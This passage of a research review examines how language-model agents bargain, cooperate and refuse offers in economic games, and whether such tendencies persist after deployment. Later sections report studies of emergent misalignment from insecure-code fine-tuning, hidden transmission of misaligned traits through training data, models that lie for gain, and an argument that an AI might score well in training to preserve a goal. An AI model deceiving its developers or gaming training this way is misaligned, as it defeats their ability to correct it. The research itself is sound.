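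The models showed no consistent difference in how they treated human and AI proposers. On average, DeepSeek and Llama 3.2 demanded more from people than from AIs, while Gemma and Llama 3.3 demanded less. Even a consistent difference would not have isolated negative reciprocity, because the comparison changes both who chose the split and who receives the rest of the money. The prompts also left open whether the players would meet again and whether anyone else would hear of the result, so demanding a high minimum could have been an attempt to build a reputation.

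As proposers, some models offered more than half the money, a pattern Araujo and Uhlig call an altruistic mode. With $10 at stake, Llama 3.3 offered nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 10 to 25% when it advised a person. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be polite causes the extreme generosity, but did not test this. In their explanations, the models often described refusal as the main risk. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely.

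Mistral's behaviour does not fit any of the four motives well. On average it offered 62% and demanded 47%. Neither a spiteful player nor one who disliked inequality would offer more than half. A selfish player would have no reason to either, because an equal split is already very likely to be accepted.

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly by offering 17 open models (1 to 20 billion parameters) €8 out of €40 in a one-shot ultimatum game. In most prompts, they told the model to represent a person with a certain level of the "dark factor", a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. Level 1 described a fair and cooperative person, and level 5 a ruthless one who might even enjoy other people's suffering.

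| Dark-factor level | Offers refused |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1% |
| 2 | about 22% |
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 24.6% |

The figure for level 2 follows from the average over all levels, which was 20%. People in the study that Ferraz and colleagues used for comparison refused the same offer 19% of the time. But individual models differed widely. Five models accepted every time at every level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 refused about 80% of the time. In an earlier version of the study, *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025), 11 of the 17 models accepted more than half the time at every level. Five others mostly refused at level 1, and Qwen 2.5 began to do so at level 4.

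Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 accepted every offer at every level, while GPT-4.1 switched between accepting and refusing as the level changed, with no clear pattern.

Models refused most often at the two ends of the scale, much as the most and least generous dictators did in the experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Models in a fair role may have turned down offers in order to punish unfairness, and models in a ruthless role may have done so out of spite. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the refusals at level 5 could also come from safety training, which may make models resist extremely selfish roles.

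The comparison with selfish people is hard to use because Ferraz and colleagues write in some places that people with high dark-factor scores accept unfair offers more often, but in their statistics these people accept them much less often.

Refusals also depended heavily on how the prompt described the role. In a further test on five models, Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the descriptions so that fair characters felt compelled to punish greed and ruthless ones regarded €8 as better than nothing. The models then accepted more often in more selfish roles, whereas with the original descriptions they had accepted less often. These models could evidently act out either pattern on request, so their refusals in a role are poor evidence of what they would do without one. Ferraz and colleagues also tested models without a role. Only the earlier version of the study includes those answers in its average,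 and the difference between the two versions' averages implies that models without a role refused about 18% of the time.

Neither team varied whether later partners could see a refusal, drew offers at random, or let proposers keep their share after a refusal. Nor did either team compare a model's refusals with its giving in the dictator game, or let it give up payoff to harm a fair partner. The two studies therefore tested none of the cells in the table of motives. Earlier sections covered related experiments, but Jung and colleagues compared public and anonymous choices in the prisoner's dilemma, and Polachek and colleagues tested models as dictators, not as responders.

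All five tests should be easier to run on one model than on people. Researchers can start a fresh copy for each question, so its answer in one game does not influence the next. They should also ask each question in several ways, because a difference between the answers to two prompts may come from the wording. Taylor recommends checking measurements of spite and similar tendencies for this problem.

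### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Both studies prompted the models to explain their choices. An accurate explanation would identify the motive, but a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not describe what caused its choice.

Ferraz and colleagues asked each model to make a decision and then justify it. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the justification cannot have caused the decision. The model may have made up a plausible reason afterwards.

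As the assigned role became more selfish, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%, and the share that mentioned gain rose from 30% to 73%. Responders' acceptance rates rose up to level 3 and then fell, while self-interested language kept increasing. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models reason according to their roles but that training limits how far this affects their choices. A simpler possibility is that the role influences how a model words its answer much more than whether it accepts.

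Araujo and Uhlig asked models to explain their choice before giving a number, so the explanation could influence the answer. But they warn against treating the explanation as proof that the model reasoned coherently. Some models described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Others cited tit-for-tat in a game with only one round. Citing it could reflect training on repeated games or simply repeat a memorized phrase.

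A model's explanation for refusing an offer is mainly useful for choosing the next test. If the model writes that it is refusing to get better offers later, researchers can tell it there will be no later offers. If it still refuses and now cites fairness, the wish for better offers was not necessary for its refusal.

### An agent that refuses only when observed

Suppose that, across many fresh copies and differently worded prompts, an agent consistently refuses 2 units out of 10 when later proposers will see its choice, but accepts when nobody else will see it. This rules out a fixed habit of refusing such offers, as well as any dislike of inequality, negative reciprocity or spite strong enough to make the agent refuse without an audience. In the simple models, its envy weight can be at most 1/3 and its spite weight at most 1/4.

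The agent could still be spiteful, but less strongly. With a spite weight of 0.2, accepting 2 units while the proposer gets 8 is worth 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4 units to the agent. It therefore accepts in private, but refuses in public if the reputation it gains is worth more than 0.4 units. A selfish agent refuses only if the reputation is worth more than 2. Researchers could tell the two apart by making a refusal raise the agent's later earnings by 1 unit in total. The selfish agent would accept the offer, while the mildly spiteful one would refuse it.

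The agent might also respond differently to other offers. An average responder in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment would refuse 3.5 units only if later proposers could see her record, but she would refuse 2 units either way. Similarly, an agent that refuses 2 units only in public might refuse 1 even in private, so researchers need to test several offers before concluding that it refuses only for its reputation.

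The result also depends on who sees the agent's choice. Later proposers can respond to a refusal by making better offers, so an agent that refuses only in front of them may well be maximising its payoff. Refusing only in front of human raters does not maximise payoff, because raters cannot make better offers, but training may have rewarded the agent for refusing there. Researchers could distinguish these cases by showing the choice only to later proposers in one version and only to raters in another.

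If the agent instead refused an offer of 2 units both with and without observers, and understood the difference between the two cases, reputation could not be its only motive. Researchers could then let the proposer keep the other 8 units even if the agent refused, and not tell the proposer about the refusal. An agent that still refused would probably be following a habit, because it would lose 2 units without affecting anyone else.

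## Whether deliberation removes one-shot generosity and refusal

Another way to tell a habit from a value is to make the agent think before it acts. Suppose an agent gives away 40 units out of 100 as a dictator when it answers immediately. If it gives only because giving usually raised its payoff in training, it should give less once it works out that it will get nothing back in a single game. If it values an equal split for its own sake, it should keep giving even after working out how much it gives up. Similarly, an agent that refuses low offers out of a habit of holding out for better terms should accept 2 units out of 10 once it works out that no later offer depends on its answer, while one that wants to punish the proposer should still refuse.

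This prediction is about how one agent plays the same game when it thinks for a longer or shorter time. Many studies of language models instead compare two models, one of which has been trained to reason at length. That training may change a model's goals as well as how well it calculates. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) notes that many benchmarks used to develop reasoning models reward outperforming others, and suggests that the models may bring the same outlook to games in which both sides can gain. A reasoning model may therefore give less because training changed its goals, rather than because deliberation corrected an old habit.

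### The dispute about people

Li and Shirado took their title from an experiment on people by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in which subjects played a single public goods game in anonymous groups of four. Some had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the laboratory version, subjects who met the deadline contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money than those who waited as instructed. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this difference.

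In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. Analysing the data in the same way, they found a difference of 10.4 points. But this analysis leaves out everyone who missed the deadline, about two thirds of the people under time pressure. The people who remain decide quickly and may be more generous however long they have to think. With everyone included, the difference was −0.4 points, compared with 8.6 in the original data.

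Reviews of the wider literature also disagree. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition over deliberation, but only in games where cooperating could not benefit the player. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) analysed 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion. Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment found weaker spillover among reflective subjects, which fits Rand's result, but it compared different people and so doesn't show that thinking for longer changes how a person plays. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that deliberation will make an AI agent less generous.

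### Making one model reason for longer

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, a model without built-in reasoning, in a public goods game with one round. Each of four players had 100 points and could either keep them or put them all into a pot, which was doubled and split equally among the four. A contributor got back 50 of her own 100 points, so contributing left her 50 points worse off whatever the others did.

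GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. When they instead showed the model its first answer and let it revise, contributions fell by 57.7%, to about 40%. Being asked to reconsider may suggest to a model that its answer was wrong, and since nearly all the first answers were to contribute, almost any change would reduce contributions. That explanation doesn't apply to the written steps, because the model wrote them before giving any answer.

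These results come from a single model, so differences in training between models can't explain them. But the reasoning may have changed the model's goal. The prompt did not ask GPT-4o to earn as many points as possible, yet in one example the last of its five reasoning steps was about uncertainty and maximising self-interest. A model that has no use for points may adopt this goal because analyses of public goods games usually assume it.

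Li and Shirado's prompts also said that "future interaction" was uncertain, to avoid the effects of an announced last round. A model that thought carefully about this prompt could therefore reasonably have cooperated. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up 100 points so that the partner received 200. By the formula for cooperation under uncertainty given earlier, if a repeated game would last ten rounds and every partner reciprocates, giving has the higher expected payoff when the chance of repetition exceeds 1/9.

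### Reasoning models give less

Li and Shirado then took five model families and compared versions with and without built-in reasoning, running each version 100 times per game. For OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they compared two different models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, they switched extended thinking off and on. The arrows show the change from the version without reasoning to the one with it.

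| Models | Given as dictator | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0% → 9.9% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

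All 15 comparisons show a fall, though DeepSeek's fall from 3% to 0% in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to chance. A misapplied habit would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the habit came from repeated play. A model trained to be agreeable could also give by default and stop after calculating the payoffs.

The comparisons for Claude and Qwen are the most informative because each model's training was the same with and without thinking. Thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation but hardly affected Claude's. Even these comparisons have a weakness, since training may have taught a model to look for the highest score specifically in thinking mode. But Claude still cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas when thinking, so thinking does not always lead a model to treat generosity as a mistake.

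The one-shot prompts in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* partly address the uncertainty about future rounds. On these prompts too, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also defected almost always when another round was likely, so they do not seem to have defected because they recognised that a game was one-shot.

### Refusals and punishment do not fall as consistently

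Li and Shirado also tested three kinds of punishment. In the ultimatum game, each model stated the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. In the other two games, it could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had either kept everything after the model had given points, or taken points from a third player.

| Models | Minimum acceptable offer | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished on another's behalf |
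|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

In all five model families, reasoning reduced punishment of a partner who gave nothing. But the lowest offer the models would accept clearly fell only in Qwen, and it rose in DeepSeek and Claude. An offer of 15 out of 100 is above DeepSeek-V3's average minimum but below R1's, so reasoning made the DeepSeek model more likely to turn down money.

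R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but punished every player who took from someone else. A taste for equality would not easily explain this, because it should also have made R1 contribute. R1's behavior is closer to the strong taste for reciprocity that evolved in the model by Berninghaus and colleagues, which leads agents to punish unkindness but does not require them to be generous. But since R1 did not know whether it would meet the proposer again, its higher minimum acceptable offer could also be a bargaining position.

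Some of the falls in the two tables may reflect the order of the options rather than a change in generosity or punishment. In the prompts for all four two-option games, Option A was the costly act, either giving or punishing. A model that tended to choose the first option would appear both generous and punitive until reasoning corrected that tendency. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future tests. The dictator and ultimatum games avoid this problem because the model answers with a number. In these games, reasoning reduced giving in every family but did not move the minimum acceptable offer in a consistent direction.

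The habit view explains giving better than refusing. If both were defaults that usually raise payoffs in repeated play, thinking about a one-shot game should weaken both. To test refusals properly, researchers would have to switch thinking on and off in one model, tell it that the game is anonymous and has only one round, and check that it believes this.

Evidence from newer models on ultimatum bargaining mostly concerns proposers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes a small test of Claude Opus 4.8, with 10 simulations per condition. When assigned greedy beliefs and paired with a fair or greedy responder, the model proposed an equal split whether or not it was prompted to reason about each side's thinking. With a selfless responder, it kept 89 to 90% of the total. The equal splits could come from a value the model still acts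 on after reasoning, or from caution about being refused.

### What selfish play cost in a repeated game

In their last experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, and each player received 100 new points every round. The groups ranged from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1, and each mixture played the game 100 times. The more copies of o1 a group contained, the less it earned.

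Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points in total, and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals appear to count only gains beyond the points the players were given, since four players who always contributed would gain 4,000. If so, each copy of GPT-4o gained about 98 points per round and each copy of o1 about 19. Keeping the points maximises a player's payoff in a single game, but a group whose members nearly all kept them missed most of what it could have gained over ten rounds.

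In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two copies of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% at the start to below 50%.

In the groups made up only of o1, contributions stayed at about 20%, the same rate as in the one-round game. According to an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would be repeated, but told them in the prompt after each round that they would play again with the same group. If reasoning had mainly helped o1 to distinguish single games from repeated ones, it should have contributed more once it knew it would play again. However, contributing would still have been a poor choice if o1 expected the others not to respond.

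*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning models contributed little in a repeated game. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2.

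Within one reasoning model, however, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It also used more punishments relative to rewards as the setting increased. Contributions of 12.6 would give each player about 47.5 tokens per round if nobody used sanctions, but players at the high setting earned only 37, so punishment probably destroyed about 10 tokens per player per round. The trend conflicts with the idea that more thinking always makes a model give less and punish less, but it is tentative because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once.

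### Newer models often keep cooperating

Affonso's comparison of 25 models found hardly any effect of built-in reasoning. Across ten cooperation games, Affonso reports the following cooperation rates:

| Models | Without thinking mode | With thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the games had an announced length of ten rounds, so cooperating could benefit a player in every round but the last. The models without a thinking mode also wrote out reasons for their choices, which may have had much the same effect as the reasoning steps Li and Shirado required from GPT-4o.

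*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. On average, the older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time, and the newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) between 52% and 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

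De Melo and colleagues also tested the models in a harmony game, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Better reasoning can therefore increase cooperation when it earns more, so the newer models probably have not simply become more selfish.

In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation and sometimes cooperated with the others. When the partner cooperated, a player earned 5 points by cooperating and 7 by defecting, so Claude usually gave up 2 points. Claude probably understood the payoffs, because it defected against exploitative partners in this game and cooperated with them in the harmony game. It may value cooperation or fairness,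 or it may have been repaying the partner's earlier generosity, which it could not do in a one-shot game.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of thinking because, as De Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but did not ask the older ones to do so in the main runs. When they reduced the newer models' thinking, these models still did better than the older generation in the harmony game, which suggests that some of the improvement came from training.

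### What the model thinks about

Reasoning models can reach opposite conclusions about cooperation partly because they reason about different things. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models often defected because they calculated the expected payoff of a single turn, even though the game was repeated. More reasoning of this kind would make a model defect more consistently without helping it detect whether there are later rounds.

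Reasoning models also differ in how often they think strategically. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent can help others without reducing its own payoff. OpenAI's o3 explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of theirs. Withholding help protected no payoff, so o3 seems to have applied a bargaining strategy where it did not belong. This is also a misapplied habit, but here the model's deliberation expressed the habit instead of correcting it.

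In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models in repeated games with a 99% chance of another round. Cooperation often collapsed when models could see a longer record of past play, and removing the written reasoning often made the collapse less severe. They then changed the content of the reasoning directly by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which were not in its training data.

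Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever the reasons. If it did learn to think about the future, deliberation could preserve a habit from repeated play, because the model might decide to cooperate in a one-shot game by reasoning about later rounds that don't exist. Liu and colleagues' games nearly always continued, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model would do this.

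## Whether the behaviour lasts after deployment

An agent that rejects an offer of 2 units out of 10 in a one-shot game at release may not do so a year later. Even if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, it may encounter situations unlike its training games, or adapt during a conversation in which rejecting offers gains it nothing. Its developer may also train it further or replace it with a new model. The tendency could survive some of these changes but not others, for example by persisting in every new setting but disappearing after a few hundred training updates.

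Most of the evidence concerns cooperation, harmful advice or video games, so applying it to refusals involves some guesswork.

### The same weights in a new setting

An agent in a new setting can keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Heading right had earned the same reward in training as heading for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

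In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the coin when it was placed randomly. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A bargaining agent's results could be misleading in the same way. It may accept 90% of the offers it receives only because few of them are low.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to refusing offers. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Like collecting a key, refusing a low offer in a repeated game is valuable only for what it brings later. An agent whose refusals always improved later offers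 in training might still refuse in a one-shot game, where there are no later offers.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, even when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Including a small share of single games in training might not work as well for refusals, because the agent has less to gain by learning the exception. A CoinRun agent that missed every misplaced coin would lose 2% of its reward. Suppose 2% of a responder's training games are single games with an offer of 2, and the rest are the ten-round games described earlier, in which refusing once brings a total of 45. Refusing in every single game would lose the responder 0.04 units per game, averaged over all its training games, or about 0.1% of its total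 payoff.

### Narrow training and broad traits

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated settings. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model showed harmful attitudes in 20% of its answers, for example by asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Unlike the CoinRun agents, these models did not seem to pursue any particular wrong goal.

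The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, even though the code was the same. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the examples. They did not test bargaining, but if the same holds there, two developers could train a model on identical refusals and get different agents. If one presented the refusals as revenge on greedy proposers and the other as a way to get better terms, the first agent would be more likely to become vengeful in general.

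They also found that models gave more harmful answers when a question was formatted like the training data. Similarly, a habit of refusing that a model learned from the training games could be stronger in negotiations laid out like those games than in ordinary conversation. If the model learned the habit from chat, it could be stronger in conversation.

Fine-tuning a model on even a short questionnaire can shift several traits at once. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer personality questionnaires as a narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian (coldly manipulative) person would. The smallest training set had 36 items. Models trained only on Machiavellian answers also scored higher on a separate test of the other two traits. Their psychopathy score rose from 2.16 to 3.86 and their narcissism score from 2.65 to 3.60.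 They endorsed harmful acts in 54.0% of dilemmas where the harm was wrong by any common moral standard, while the original models did so in 22.3%.

We can't tell from these changes whether the models would refuse low offers. In a deception task, models trained on all three traits together told an average of 1.44 lies in three trials, up from 1.03. The lies increased the model's own payoff at its partner's expense, as a selfish agent's would, and a selfish agent would also accept an offer of 2 units out of 10.

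The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains such broad shifts in terms of personas, which it loosely defines as "collections of correlated propensities". Some traits tend to occur together in the text that models learn from, so if later training reinforces one of them, the model may start to show the others. The agenda focuses particularly on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. *What is malevolence* gives some support for grouping these traits. It reports that most dark traits in people correlate with one another, and it includes spitefulness and vengefulness among them.

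Training on repeated games in which refusing low offers raises an agent's total payoff would reward both a vengeful persona and a shrewd negotiator, but only the vengeful persona would still refuse in an anonymous one-shot game. We therefore can't use the persona account to predict how the agent will act in one-shot games unless we know which persona it has learned.

The account may also apply less to agents that learn from payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it more likely to hold for training that teaches a model to follow instructions than for reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. Game payoffs are such results. If so, an agent that learned to refuse from examples of human conversation is more likely to pick up a whole vengeful character than one that learned from its payoffs.

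### Adjusting during a conversation

A language model can change its behaviour during a conversation without any change to its weights. Affonso measured how often models cooperated in repeated games depending on what the partner had done in the round before:

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
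| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models responded strongly to their partners, but GPT-5 Nano hardly responded. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Flash a grudge-holder and compares its play to permanent retaliation. The figures don't establish that, because a tit-for-tat player would also never cooperate right after its partner defects. Telling the two apart would require checking whether Gemini starts cooperating again once its partner does.

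Reacting to a partner's last move is also easier than noticing that one's own strategy is failing. A direct test of whether an agent notices would pair it with a proposer who offers 2 units out of 10 in every round, whatever the agent does. An agent that refuses to get better offers in later rounds should stop refusing after a few rounds. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models noticed when an opponent switched strategy in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is unclear how quickly they adapted, since the summary describes them as slower than people but also as changing strategy 24.5 rounds earlier.

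An agent in a one-shot game has no second round to adjust in, so it can learn only from its other deals. Suppose it is offered 2 units in each of 1,000 one-shot deals and starts by refusing. If it can read the results of its earlier deals and stops refusing after five, it loses 10 units in total. If it has no record of earlier deals in each new conversation, it refuses every offer and loses 2,000.

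### From one model to the next

A user who gets used to an agent's behaviour may find that the next version behaves quite differently. Affonso compared successive models in ten cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three games about shared resources or costs. Average cooperation changed as follows:

| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
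| OpenAI Mini (4o, 4.1, 5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano (4.1, 5) | 15.1% | – | 1.5% |
| Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, and Google's became much more cooperative. By Affonso's figures, a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. He warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation fell from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

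The fall in cooperation may not extend to OpenAI's larger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But some of the gap between large and small models may come from the difference in opponents, because the large models played only against fixed strategies, while the small ones also played one another.

A model that cooperates more in a repeated game may not be giving up more payoff. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, defected in the last round. More cooperative models did not bargain more softly either. When models played one another, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the sum, regardless of their cooperation rates. So if a new version cooperates more, a buyer can infer little from that about which offers it will refuse.

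*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) treats the repeated release of new agents as cultural evolution. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, a donor decided how much to give away, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had treated an earlier partner, how that partner had treated someone else, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. The process continued for ten generations.

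The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all long superseded. Over the generations, cooperation tended to rise among Claude agents and fall among GPT-4o agents, with no clear trend among Gemini agents. Claude's results varied widely across its five runs. In its most successful run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six of the generations, compared with two for GPT-4o. Claude agents also earned more when they could pay to punish others, but the other two models did not benefit.

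The same rule for choosing survivors produced opposite trends in different models. But the experiment is only loosely comparable to the release of new models. The agents passed on their strategies in prompts, so the weights never changed, and generosity could benefit an agent because later donors might hear of it. Vallinder and Hughes also selected agents by rank, which in principle rewards an agent for making others poorer.

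Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, and this can pass on traits that nobody sees in the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They had it write sequences of numbers, removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the newly trained model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control models.

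The traits passed from one model to the other only when both had the same or a closely matched base model. If spite can pass on the same way, which Cloud and colleagues did not test, an update built on the same base could inherit it from data that contain no negotiations. A successor built on a new base would not inherit it this way, but could still learn it from refusals that appear in the data.

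### Whether further training would remove it

Further training can weaken a tendency if it includes situations where the tendency lowers the reward. When Tennant and colleagues retrained their selfish models with a moral reward, most of the selfish play disappeared. Training that contains no bargaining would not directly correct a habit of refusing offers, though the results on insecure code suggest that unrelated training could still strengthen or weaken it.

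Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last longer than other parts of an agent's policy, because agents generally act to preserve what they want. An agent that refuses only out of habit has no reason to protect the habit, whereas one that wants greedy proposers to suffer may have a reason to protect that wish. How much the developer can do about it depends on what they call path dependence, which is how far an AI's final goal depends on the course its training took. Their argument for the case of high path dependence has three premises:

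1. Early in training, the AI acts on a loose collection of motivations that help it earn reward. One of them might be to harm partners who make low offers.
2. At some point, some of these motivations settle into a fairly coherent goal.
3. By then, the AI understands how its training works. It concludes that the best way to achieve its goal is to score well in training, so that it eventually gets to act in the real world.

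If all this holds, an agent that wants to punish low offers would learn to accept them in later training without losing the wish to punish, so the developer would have to act before the goal formed. That requires predicting which early motivations a given kind of training produces and whether they will lead to a more or less spiteful goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either can be predicted. They would lose interest in the approach if, for example, it turned out that even long training with other agents never gives neural networks motivations that depend on whether others get what they want.

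The third premise requires the most of the AI. A model with two billion parameters, like the one Tennant and colleagues retrained, probably does not plan around its own training, so their success is weak evidence about an agent that does.

With low path dependence, early training does not affect the agent's final behaviour, which depends only on what behaviour the training objective favours most and what kinds of solution the training process tends to find. A developer could then reduce spite by changing the objective, for example by training less in contests where only the top scorer wins. This also assumes that the agent adopts the objective as its own goal and applies it as intended in new situations, and that the training process does not favour agents that merely pretend to share the developer's aims.

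Developers could test directly whether a model's refusals depend on the order of its training. They could train some copies of the model on repeated bargaining and then on single games, train others in the reverse order, and finish both groups on the same mixture of games. If the two groups still refused different offers in single games, the order of training would have had a lasting effect. Developers would need several runs in each order.

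### Ways to make spite less likely

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training, based on the four routes to spite described earlier, but report no tests of them. The simplest is to select agents on their absolute score instead of their rank, so that they gain nothing by lowering others' scores. Researchers could easily test this by adapting Vallinder and Hughes's experiment so that all agents above a fixed score survive, instead of the richest half.

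Developers could also filter the human examples that a model imitates, or instruct the people providing them not to retaliate pointlessly. This works much better if the examples are labelled with the kind of game they came from. In the invented example above, deleting every refusal in a single game turns 56 refusals among 100 records into 48 among 92. An imitator that cannot tell the games apart would still refuse 52% of low offers, down from 56%. With labels, it would stop refusing in single games.

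Filtering is less reliable when another AI wrote the examples, because experiments by Cloud and colleagues suggest that removing every visible sign of a trait may not remove the trait.

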